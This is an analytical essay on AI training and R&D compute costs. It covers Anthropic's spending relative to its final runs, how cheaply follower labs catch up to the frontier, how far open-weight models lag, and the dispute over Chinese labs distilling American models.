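Very little of this money seems to go on final training runs. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, and many with considerably less. At the first section's illustrative price and 40 percent utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $139 million. Anthropic spent an average of $108 million a day on compute in the third quarter, so that run would take up less than a day and a half of spending, or 1.4 percent of the quarter's total.

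The illustrative price may be too low. backslashN reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the limit includes reinforcement learning, which uses chips less fully than pretraining does. If average utilisation were only 10 percent, the same run would cost about $560 million, which is still less than 6 percent of the quarter's bill.

Anthropic trains several models a year. Training a dozen at the limit in the first nine months of 2026 would have cost it $1.7 billion at the illustrative price, while its compute bill for those months was $18.8 billion.

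The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a comment on backslashN's post that the disclosure is consistent with larger runs for Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Claude Opus 5.5. The disclosure also covers only released models. Outside estimates can't fill the gap because they may be wrong by a factor of 30, according to Ritchie (2026) in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*. Ritchie also found that no developer had published an exact figure for any of the leading models on a recent timeline.

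Anthropic had a policy reason to make the disclosure. California and New York use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold in their AI safety laws. Anthropic had been asking since June for a threshold of 10^25, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article. Still, Kaplan and McCandlish, unlike outside estimators, know how much compute Anthropic's runs used.

Kaplan also thinks the limit could hold for some time. As AI speeds up research, a lab might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it did nothing to slow its research. If so, the final run would use a fixed amount of compute, and cheaper chips would lower its cost. At the current 49 percent annual improvement in price-performance, a $139 million run would cost about $93 million a year later.

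### Where the rest goes

机器之心 reports that Kaplan nevertheless regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because labs need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data (training material that models generate) and reinforcement learning.

Researchers use experiments to find the compute multipliers that Amodei described. For a large enough jump in capability, it can be worth spending far more on experiments than on the final run. Suppose a lab wants a model that would take 10^28 FLOP with its current methods. At the illustrative price, the run would cost about $14 billion, and finishing it in 90 days would take a cluster worth some $170 billion. If researchers first found a tenfold multiplier, the run would cost $1.4 billion. The lab could spend up to $12.5 billion on the search and still break even on this run, and every later run would benefit too.

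Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for how quickly such improvements arrive:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Doubling R&D compute makes progress 37 percent faster, and doubling labour, which here includes work by AI as well as by people, makes it 46 percent faster. Each is more useful when there is more of the other, because researchers need compute to find out which ideas work, and extra compute helps only if they have ideas to test.

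Under this formula, a lab with a fixed research budget spends 45 percent of it on compute, whatever the price of compute. If the price halves, the lab can run twice as many experiments and its compute bill stays the same, as it does on the logarithmic curve in the single-lab model. The bill rises if the lab decides faster progress is worth a larger budget.

One reason for a lab to buy more R&D compute is that its researchers have become more productive. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's capabilities had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that this would require AI to speed up researchers' work roughly tenfold, though she calls that figure very uncertain. In Tadepalli's formula, ten times as much labour makes progress only 3.5 times as fast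 if compute stays the same, but ten times as fast if compute also increases tenfold. Anthropic therefore has good reason to buy more R&D compute even if chips don't get cheaper.

METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that the share would fall below half if Anthropic increased its R&D compute in proportion to AI's help. Anthropic had an incentive to do this, but that doesn't prove it did. On Tadepalli's account, much of Anthropic's recent progress came from spending more on compute outside the final run.

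Reinforcement learning has also weakened the link between the size of a pretraining run and the quality of the finished model. Kaplan compares OpenAI's models on loss, where lower is better, and on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
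| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3 but scored 12 points below o3. The other three had almost identical losses, so nearly all of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 must have come from later training. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had a loss of about 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

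Besides paying for reinforcement learning in the final run, a lab has to develop the tasks the model practises on. Anthropic runs thousands of these practice environments, and a mistake in how one of them rewards the model can teach it bad behaviour. Checking that the environments work also takes compute, which a finished model's FLOP count would not include.

Some R&D compute goes into models that customers can't use, at least at first. Kaplan's charts include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that Anthropic had not released by early December. The November model, which Anthropic's staff can already use, scored 186.3, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the strongest released model.

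The rest of the bill is for serving customers, and that part has presumably grown fast because sales have. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in late August. A company's total bill could therefore rise steeply even if its spending on model development barely changed.

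Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the public needs to track how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee it, and how labs allocate their compute. That allocation affects how large the final runs look. The table below divides Anthropic's $18.8 billion compute bill for the first nine months of 2026 in three hypothetical ways, assuming the company trained a dozen models at the 10^26 limit.

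| Share spent on serving | R&D compute | Twelve final runs as share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | $14.1 billion | 12 percent |
| 50 percent | $9.4 billion | 18 percent |
| 75 percent | $4.7 billion | 35 percent |

Final runs use less than half of R&D compute in every row. The share in the first row is close to Denain and Wu's estimate of about a tenth for OpenAI in 2024. Larger runs for Fable and Mythos would raise the shares, and twelve is a high count if some of the models were further-trained versions of others.

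### One run or a year at the frontier

Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. As a rough comparison, if it cost $30 million, a model at the 10^26 limit two years later cost at most 4.6 times as much, an increase of about 2.2 times a year. A compute bill growing fourfold a year would have risen 16-fold over the same period. For most of Anthropic's models, the final run has therefore become a smaller share of the company's spending.

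The largest runs may still be getting more expensive. Grok 4 would have cost about $700 million on the same assumptions. Amodei announced in late November 2026 that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and Nesov guesses that the run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. That would cost around $2.1 billion, fifteen times as much as a run at the limit. But at its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend $4.5 billion on compute during the six weeks of delay.

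The biggest training runs kept getting more expensive, at least until recently, but a lab doesn't necessarily need one of those to advance the frontier. There is much better evidence that a year at the frontier keeps getting more expensive. Anthropic's and OpenAI's bills have multiplied every year. A growing share of that money could be going to customers' usage, but a leading lab must also keep paying for research. Neither company's accounts show that cheaper chips caused the increase, and Anthropic's bill rose especially fast in a year when renting chips became more expensive.

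Most of Anthropic's 2026 models each took no more compute to train than a newcomer could buy for $140 million, but the newcomer would also need Anthropic's methods.

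## What it costs to match last year's frontier

Catch-up cost is what a follower pays to reach a capability level the frontier has already passed. Methods like Anthropic's rarely stay exclusive for long, and the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. Researchers usually estimate catch-up cost by working out how much less compute that capability takes each year, then adjusting for the falling price of compute.

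### Measuring the fall in compute

The estimates require a way to compare models released years apart, but most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models approach full marks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, using the values that best fit 1,324 test scores. A model scores about 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. On this scale, the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

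They then related capability, C, to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b measures the quality of a developer's methods and data. Estimating k requires models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way. Enough data was available for three such families: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, which means ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability.

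Among the models that set capability records, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of about six each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

Most of the uncertainty comes from k. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold annual fall, while Llama 3.1 alone gives a 20-fold fall. The estimate is higher when compute adds less capability, because better methods must then explain more of the progress. Across the three model families, estimates range from no improvement to 50-fold a year. Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the best methods for their size, whether or not they set capability records, and estimated about ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

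A more direct method doesn't use k. It takes a capability level, finds each model that reached it with less compute than any model before, and fits a line to the falling compute. For models released from 2023 to 2025, the median fall across capability levels is 16-fold a year, and an average that gives more weight to levels with better data is nearly 60-fold. But each line is fitted to only a handful of models, and the results for individual levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold.

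Models that used unusually large amounts of compute could be inflating these figures. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of these levels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it a week later with about a fourteenth of the compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates. The gap arose because Grok 3 had used far more compute than it needed, not because training methods improved 14-fold in a week. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, is also reputed to have used more compute than it needed. However, leaving both models out only lowers the weighted average to 44-fold, and the median stays at 16-fold. The two models therefore don't explain the result, though catching up with a wasteful leader is certainly cheaper than catching up with an efficient one.

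The sixfold and 60-fold figures differ partly because the methods count different things. Ho and colleagues excluded models known to be distilled from others, to isolate the effect of compute in the final run. A follower spends less if it can learn from existing models, so an estimate of catch-up cost should include that saving. But developers may tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, which would make compute requirements appear to fall faster than they do.

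Higher running costs also offset some of the saving on training. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to about a 40-fold reduction a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and costs more to run on the same questions despite being smaller.

In a later review of the evidence for Epoch AI, Anson Ho guessed that the true rate is around tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between twofold and 50-fold. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but thinks several-fold a year is likely because quite different methods support it. One simple comparison suggests a lower rate of two- to fivefold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

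### A $500 million result two years later

Suppose a leader spends $500 million on a final training run. If better methods cut the compute requirement sixfold each year and chip price-performance improves by 49 percent each year, the cost of the same capability falls about ninefold annually (6 × 1.49). A follower could match the result for $56 million after one year and $6 million after two.

Taking logarithms, as with the growth in training compute, chips account for log 1.49 ÷ log 8.94, or 18 percent of the fall. Their share is smaller still if methods improve faster:

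| Yearly gain from methods | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Chips' share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | $168 million | $56 million | 37 percent |
| 6-fold | $56 million | $6.3 million | 18 percent |
| 10-fold | $34 million | $2.3 million | 15 percent |
| 50-fold | $6.7 million | $0.1 million | 9 percent |

Cheaper chips are therefore a fairly minor cause of catch-up, just as they are a minor cause of growth at the frontier. If the price of all compute halved, the follower's bill would fall from $56 million to $28 million, but the follower could save as much by waiting 3.8 months. If chip prices halved but servers, buildings and power cost the same as before, the follower could match the saving by waiting about a month.

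A follower that rents its chips may not have had even the 49 percent gain in 2026, because compute became no cheaper to rent that year. If methods improve sixfold and rents stay flat, matching the leader's $500 million result a year later costs $83 million. That is about 50 percent more than in the original example, but still a sixth of what the leader paid.

### Better data and larger runs

The example leaves out the cost of data, which has probably been rising. Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could explain a tenfold annual improvement. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs aren't all that different. Much of the gain probably came from better data, including text that other models generated. In an early example of distillation, a small model, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent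 of the performance of the model it was trained to imitate, with 3 percent of the compute.

Good data can be expensive. Ho notes that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data and on practice environments for reinforcement learning. If a follower has to buy similar data, its total cost falls more slowly than its compute bill, though the two may fall at a similar rate if it can generate the data cheaply with someone else's model.

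The example also assumes that better methods help small runs as much as large ones, but some clearly help large runs more. Ho describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives more than 20,000 times less, though that is far beyond the range of the experiments.

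*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar pattern. Josephson's team added several known improvements to a small version of GPT-2. Three that work at any scale together helped as much as a 3.5-fold increase in compute. Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, gave no training benefit. From this and a review of earlier work, Josephson argues that labs with a lot of compute have an advantage in finding the most valuable methods, because those methods may look useless in a small experiment.

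That advantage matters less to a follower that copies a method after someone else has shown it works. The follower's run is also large compared with these experiments. At the first section's illustrative price, $500 million pays for about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and two years of sixfold annual improvement reduce the requirement to 10^25 FLOP. Most of the scale-dependent gains should be available at that size. A university group with a thousandth of that compute might get far fewer of them.

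### What followers have paid for a run

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known case. According to Josephson, its final run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a variant of the H100 with slower connections. At $2 an hour, that comes to $5.6 million, in line with the roughly $6 million DeepSeek reported for the run. DeepSeek's figure excludes research, staff and the purchase of the cluster.

DeepSeek V3's $5.6 million was low even for a single training run. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, took 30.84 million GPU-hours on the faster H100, or about $62 million at the same hourly price. But V3 was a long way behind the best closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which tracks open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, puts V3 level with Claude 3 Opus, a model 9.8 months older. If costs fall ninefold a year, matching V3 9.8 months earlier would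 have cost about $33 million. Amodei gave a similar figure, a few tens of millions, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so V3 looks cheap but not far below the trend.

DeepSeek's next model, the reasoning model R1, is harder to fit to that trend. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, against a speculative 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1 at 130 days behind the frontier. Sixfold annual progress would reduce the compute requirement by slightly less than half in that time, but the two estimates imply a reduction of about nine-tenths.

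R1 isn't the only example. Epoch AI publishes compute estimates alongside scores on its Capabilities Index, which uses the method that Ho and colleagues developed. The table adds the cost of each run at $2 per chip-hour and 40 percent utilisation:

| Model | Released | Training compute | Cost of run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | $46 million | 142.0 |
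| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP | $5.6 million | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP | $700 million | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | $92 million | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP | $5.8 million | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP | $6.1 million | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | $8.1 million | 148.2 |

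These costs are converted from outside estimates, not taken from company accounts. The figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative. Chinese labs probably get less than 40 percent utilisation from their H800s, and at 20 percent, Kimi K2.5 would have cost $16 million.

Still, the savings are too large for that to explain fully. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored slightly higher than Grok 4 about six and a half months later, with an estimated 86 times less compute. It came within two points of GPT-5 with 11 times less. These ratios differ eightfold entirely because they compare Kimi K2.5 with different leaders. GPT-5 is the more useful comparison, because Grok 4 used an unusually large amount of compute for its score.

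The estimated cost of a newer model also depends on where its training is counted from. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same base as its earlier Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, mainly by adding much more reinforcement learning. Moonshot already had the base, so it paid for just the extra training, while a newcomer starting from nothing would have to pay for both.

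### Two companies' full accounts

Stock exchange filings show how much more a follower spends than the price of its final runs. MiniMax and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, both went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI used their filings to break down what they spent in 2025:

| | MiniMax, January to September | Z.ai, January to June |
|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $142 million | $183 million |
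| Compute for customers | $38 million | $9 million |
| Staff | $48 million | $72 million |
| Other | $86 million | $48 million |
| Total | $314 million | $312 million |
| Revenue | $53 million | $27 million |

Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the two companies' final runs from the compute behind their published models. By their estimate, MiniMax's final runs cost about $32 million over a year, or 22.6 percent of its R&D compute spending, and Z.ai's cost about $27 million, or 12.3 percent. MiniMax spent about ten times its annual final-run cost in nine months, and Z.ai spent nearly twelve times its own in six months.

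MiniMax's higher share of R&D compute for final training runs depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share is about 12 percent, similar to Z.ai's and not far above OpenAI's in 2024.

On these figures, followers save less compute than one would expect from skipping experiments that the leaders have already done, which should let them devote more of their compute to final runs. A follower may know that a method works without knowing the details. Epoch AI gives an example from biology, where academics took about seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, despite knowing from the start that it could be done.

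The $56 million in the ninefold example covers only a final training run. If such runs make up 12 to 23 percent of a follower's R&D compute, its total R&D compute would cost roughly $250 million to $450 million, before paying staff or serving customers. That is still small next to what the leaders spend. Epoch AI, relying on press reports, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, about 20 times Z.ai's annual figure and nearly 30 times MiniMax's.

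### How far behind the best open-weight models are

Despite that difference in spending, the followers are close behind. Raschka measured how far open-weight models, most of which come from followers such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, lag behind closed models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. The lag is the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

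Other measures give anything from two months to ten:

| Measure | Lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, mid-2026 | 2 to 3.5 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Cybersecurity, UK government tests, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
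| Furniture assembly from photos, September 2026 | 7 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The choice of tests explains much of the range. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on nine public and eight private benchmarks, and found that open models were about four months further behind on the private ones. Developers can train models on public questions or similar ones, so a follower with limited compute can raise its public scores without improving as much at other tasks. The private results are probably a better guide to how a model will do on unfamiliar work.

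Followers also seem to do worse on long tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as a four-month-old Claude model on narrow cybersecurity tasks and a seven-month-old one on longer exercises. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models, so followers had narrowed the gap on both kinds of task.

The six-to-seven-month figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and describes the newer GLM-5.3. A cyber lag can also be partly deliberate. Maier reports that Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights, which would make the model look further behind in cybersecurity than Moonshot's methods were. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a seven-month lag in a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, so followers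 trail by more than the general indexes suggest in at least one other field.

Even two indexes from the same company can rank the same models differently. K3.1 Pro was level with Claude Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index, but *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, two points above Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5.

The measured lag also depends on the date chosen. K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind on October 23, when Moonshot began offering it through its own service, and 64 days behind on November 4, when Moonshot released the weights. The lag grew by a day each day after that. An average over several months, such as Epoch AI's, includes the long waits between releases, while a launch-day figure measures the lag at its shortest. All these measures leave out leaders' unreleased models, such as Anthropic's internal ones, so they understate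 how far followers are behind the best model in existence.

### Paying to stay three months behind

A short lag leaves little time for costs to fall. If the cost of a given result falls ninefold a year, it drops by 42 percent in three months and by 70 percent in six and a half. A follower three months behind that relied on this general trend would have to spend 58 percent of what the leader spent. Moonshot appears to have spent about a tenth as much on Kimi K2.5 as OpenAI did on GPT-5, while less than six months behind. Either followers save much more than the trend alone would allow, by copying methods and learning from the leaders' outputs, or outside estimates overstate the cost of the leaders' runs, as they did for Anthropic.

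To stay no more than a year behind the leader, a follower also has to match a better model each time. If the leader's next run costs 3.5 times as much as the last, in line with the trend in training costs, the price of matching it a year later also rises 3.5-fold. In the ninefold example, a follower would pay $56 million to match the first model and $196 million to match its successor.

The leading Chinese open-weight labs seem to have avoided that increase in their final runs, at least in 2025. From the updated R1 in May to Kimi K2.5 the following January, the top score among their models in the table rose six points, about as much as the frontier did, while their runs stayed between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If those estimates are right, nearly all of the gain came from better methods and data, and cheaper chips would have saved each lab no more than a few million dollars per run.

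Their other costs were less stable. Denain and Wu put Z.ai's spending on R&D compute at $216 million in the year to June 2025, and Epoch AI's breakdown puts $183 million of that in the last six months. If the two figures cover the same costs, which they may not quite do, Z.ai's spending rose more than fivefold from one half-year to the next. The equivalent figures for MiniMax can't both be right, because they show slightly more spending in nine months than in the twelve months that include them. Z.ai released GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7 later that year, and each took an estimated 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or about $6 million worth of compute.

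## Whether catching up amounts to entry

Moonshot seems to have come within two points of GPT-5 in less than six months, with a final training run that cost about a tenth as much. Whether it competes at the frontier depends on who buys its models. Economists usually put two products in the same market if enough customers would switch between them after a small change in price. A developer a few months behind the leaders might pass that test. It might instead sell mainly to customers who would never have paid for the best model, which would put it in a separate, cheaper market. Or its position might be insecure in either market, if its sales don't cover its costs or if it can keep up only with the leaders' help.

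### What followers get from leaders

Published methods let a follower avoid repeating the failed experiments behind them. Open-weight models can save even more, because another company has already paid for pretraining and the follower can download the model and train it further. In distillation, the follower trains its own "student" model on answers or task demonstrations generated by a strong "teacher" model.

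Developers often combine these shortcuts. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to further train Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was that a team pays for an expensive query once and can keep training on the answer.

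*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects by a developer of the open model Olmo 3, calls distillation a shortcut to more compute. To generate training data on its own chips, a lab would have to make a large financial commitment to a big research cluster, whereas it can pay for another model's output as it goes. Distillation therefore reduces both the capital a newcomer needs and its total bill.

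A follower still needs chips because, in large-scale reinforcement learning, its model has to learn from its own attempts, and Interconnects points out that generating them takes most of the compute. But a stronger model can supply the tasks and grade the attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes Chinese labs using Claude for both. This could save a follower some of the money that leaders spend on practice environments.

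### The dispute over distillation

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting the step-by-step reasoning that its models normally hide from users. In a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, OpenAI said DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work and had found new ways around its defences.

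Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of them and DeepSeek for 150,000. In September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

Anthropic's figures from the same month were much larger. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists them over different periods, so the table adds a daily average:

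| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The three labs that Anthropic accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. China's Commerce Ministry responded to the US government's accusations in September. It called them groundless and said distillation was a neutral technique that US companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, had earlier accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang,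 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Both articles appeared in the state-run Global Times.

Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate method, and leading labs routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is over permission, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

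### How much distillation contributes

Sources disagree about how much distillation helps Chinese developers. In a joint advisory quoted by CyberScoop, three US security agencies called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations instead described it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

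Everyone in this argument stands to gain from their answer. Anthropic supports export controls on chips and argues that Chinese labs' fast progress is not evidence against the controls, because that progress depends "in significant part" on American models. People close to Chinese developers have the opposite incentive.

The number of exchanges measures how hard a lab tried, but it is a poor guide to what the lab gained. Interconnects judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. For Moonshot and MiniMax, it estimated 150 billion to 400 billion tokens in total, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is plenty for the later stages of training; Olmo 3 used a dataset of 20 billion tokens for one such stage. But a teacher model's answers sometimes make the student model worse, and working out how to use them is itself a research problem.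 The post concludes that distillation probably wasn't crucial to the Chinese labs' later-stage training.

DeepSeek's results before the accusation fit that view. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored less than two points below Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which came out about eight weeks later, even though Moonshot had made more than twenty times as many exchanges with Claude as DeepSeek. This is weak evidence, since DeepSeek may have learned from OpenAI's models instead and Moonshot may have saved its data for later models.

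The judgement in Interconnects also predates the larger campaigns. DeepSeek's average daily exchanges in July were nearly six times Anthropic's entire February total for the company. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as the newsletter assumed, they would contain 1.5 trillion to 3.8 trillion tokens. Labs presumably wouldn't run campaigns this large without some benefit.

Distillation at this scale may not be cheap either. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at $50 per million output tokens. At that price, the 150 to 400 billion tokens from the earlier campaigns would cost $7.5 million to $20 million, about as much as Kimi K2.5's final run or somewhat more. The labs probably paid much less, because they used older models and bought access through resellers. Still, estimates of a follower's training compute don't include this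 cost.

A convincing test would be to train the same model twice on the same budget, once with outputs from a leading lab's model and once without. None of the accusers has reported such a comparison for a Chinese frontier model.

### If leaders shared less

Leaders have already become more secretive. Google stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning, probably because it feared distillation, but followers still stayed within months of the frontier. Followers also adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

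Anthropic's latest defences might have more effect. In its October update, the company reported early results in which the defences cut the data distillers could harvest by 90 to 99 percent. With that reduction, a campaign as large as Alibaba's would yield as much data as 1.5 million to 15 million exchanges did before. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out that month, too soon to show whether the loss matters.

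The formula for a follower's wait gives a rough estimate of the lag. Ho and colleagues estimate that methods improve sixfold a year, excluding models known to be distilled. Combined with the 49 percent annual improvement in chips, that rate implies that a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would be about 13 months behind. If leaders also kept their methods secret, and the follower's own methods improved only twofold a year, the lag would grow to about 25 months. To stay three months behind at that slower rate, a follower would have to spend about three-quarters as much as the leader on each run.

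Catching up would therefore still be possible but no longer cheap. The slower case is probably too pessimistic, because Chinese labs publish methods and weights that other followers can use, and researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs. Secrecy also reduces the leaders' sales. A lab could offer its best model only inside its own products, but according to Interconnects, no leading lab is likely to stop selling developers direct access to its models soon.

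### Methods that work best at scale

Even a method that everybody knows may help a leader more than a follower. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) distinguish methods that help at any scale from those that help mainly with large amounts of compute. From earlier papers, they estimate that the transformer cut compute requirements 20- to 50-fold, and that mixture of experts, in which only part of a model works on each token, cut them a further 7- to 11-fold. They class both as dependent on compute. Layer normalisation and rotary position embeddings, which help at any scale, each cut requirements only about 1.7-fold.

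They then tested several methods on small language models. The 3.5-fold gain that Josephson reported comes from these experiments. Each model trained for 50,000 steps. The gain is the factor by which a method reduced the compute needed to reach the same loss, so a gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
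|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Multi-query and sparse attention did better in the larger model, as the theory predicts, but neither produced a gain. The exact figures are doubtful, because the paper reports that both methods ended with a lower loss than the unmodified larger model, which by its own definition should mean a gain of at least 1. The combined gain from the other three methods roughly halved in the larger model, which suggests that some methods help small developers most. Two model sizes are too few to establish either trend.

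Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues provide stronger evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and measured how much compute each design needed to reach the same loss. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM at an easy target and 29 times less at a harder one. They also removed several later improvements from the transformer. This made it less efficient by about the same factor at every size, so those improvements don't favour large developers.

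They then extrapolated to the compute that notable models used in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. At that scale, methods had become 3,360 times as efficient since 2012. The change from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88 percent of the progress on a logarithmic scale. A developer using only 10^16 FLOP would have become about 20 times as efficient, a smaller gain than it got from better hardware.

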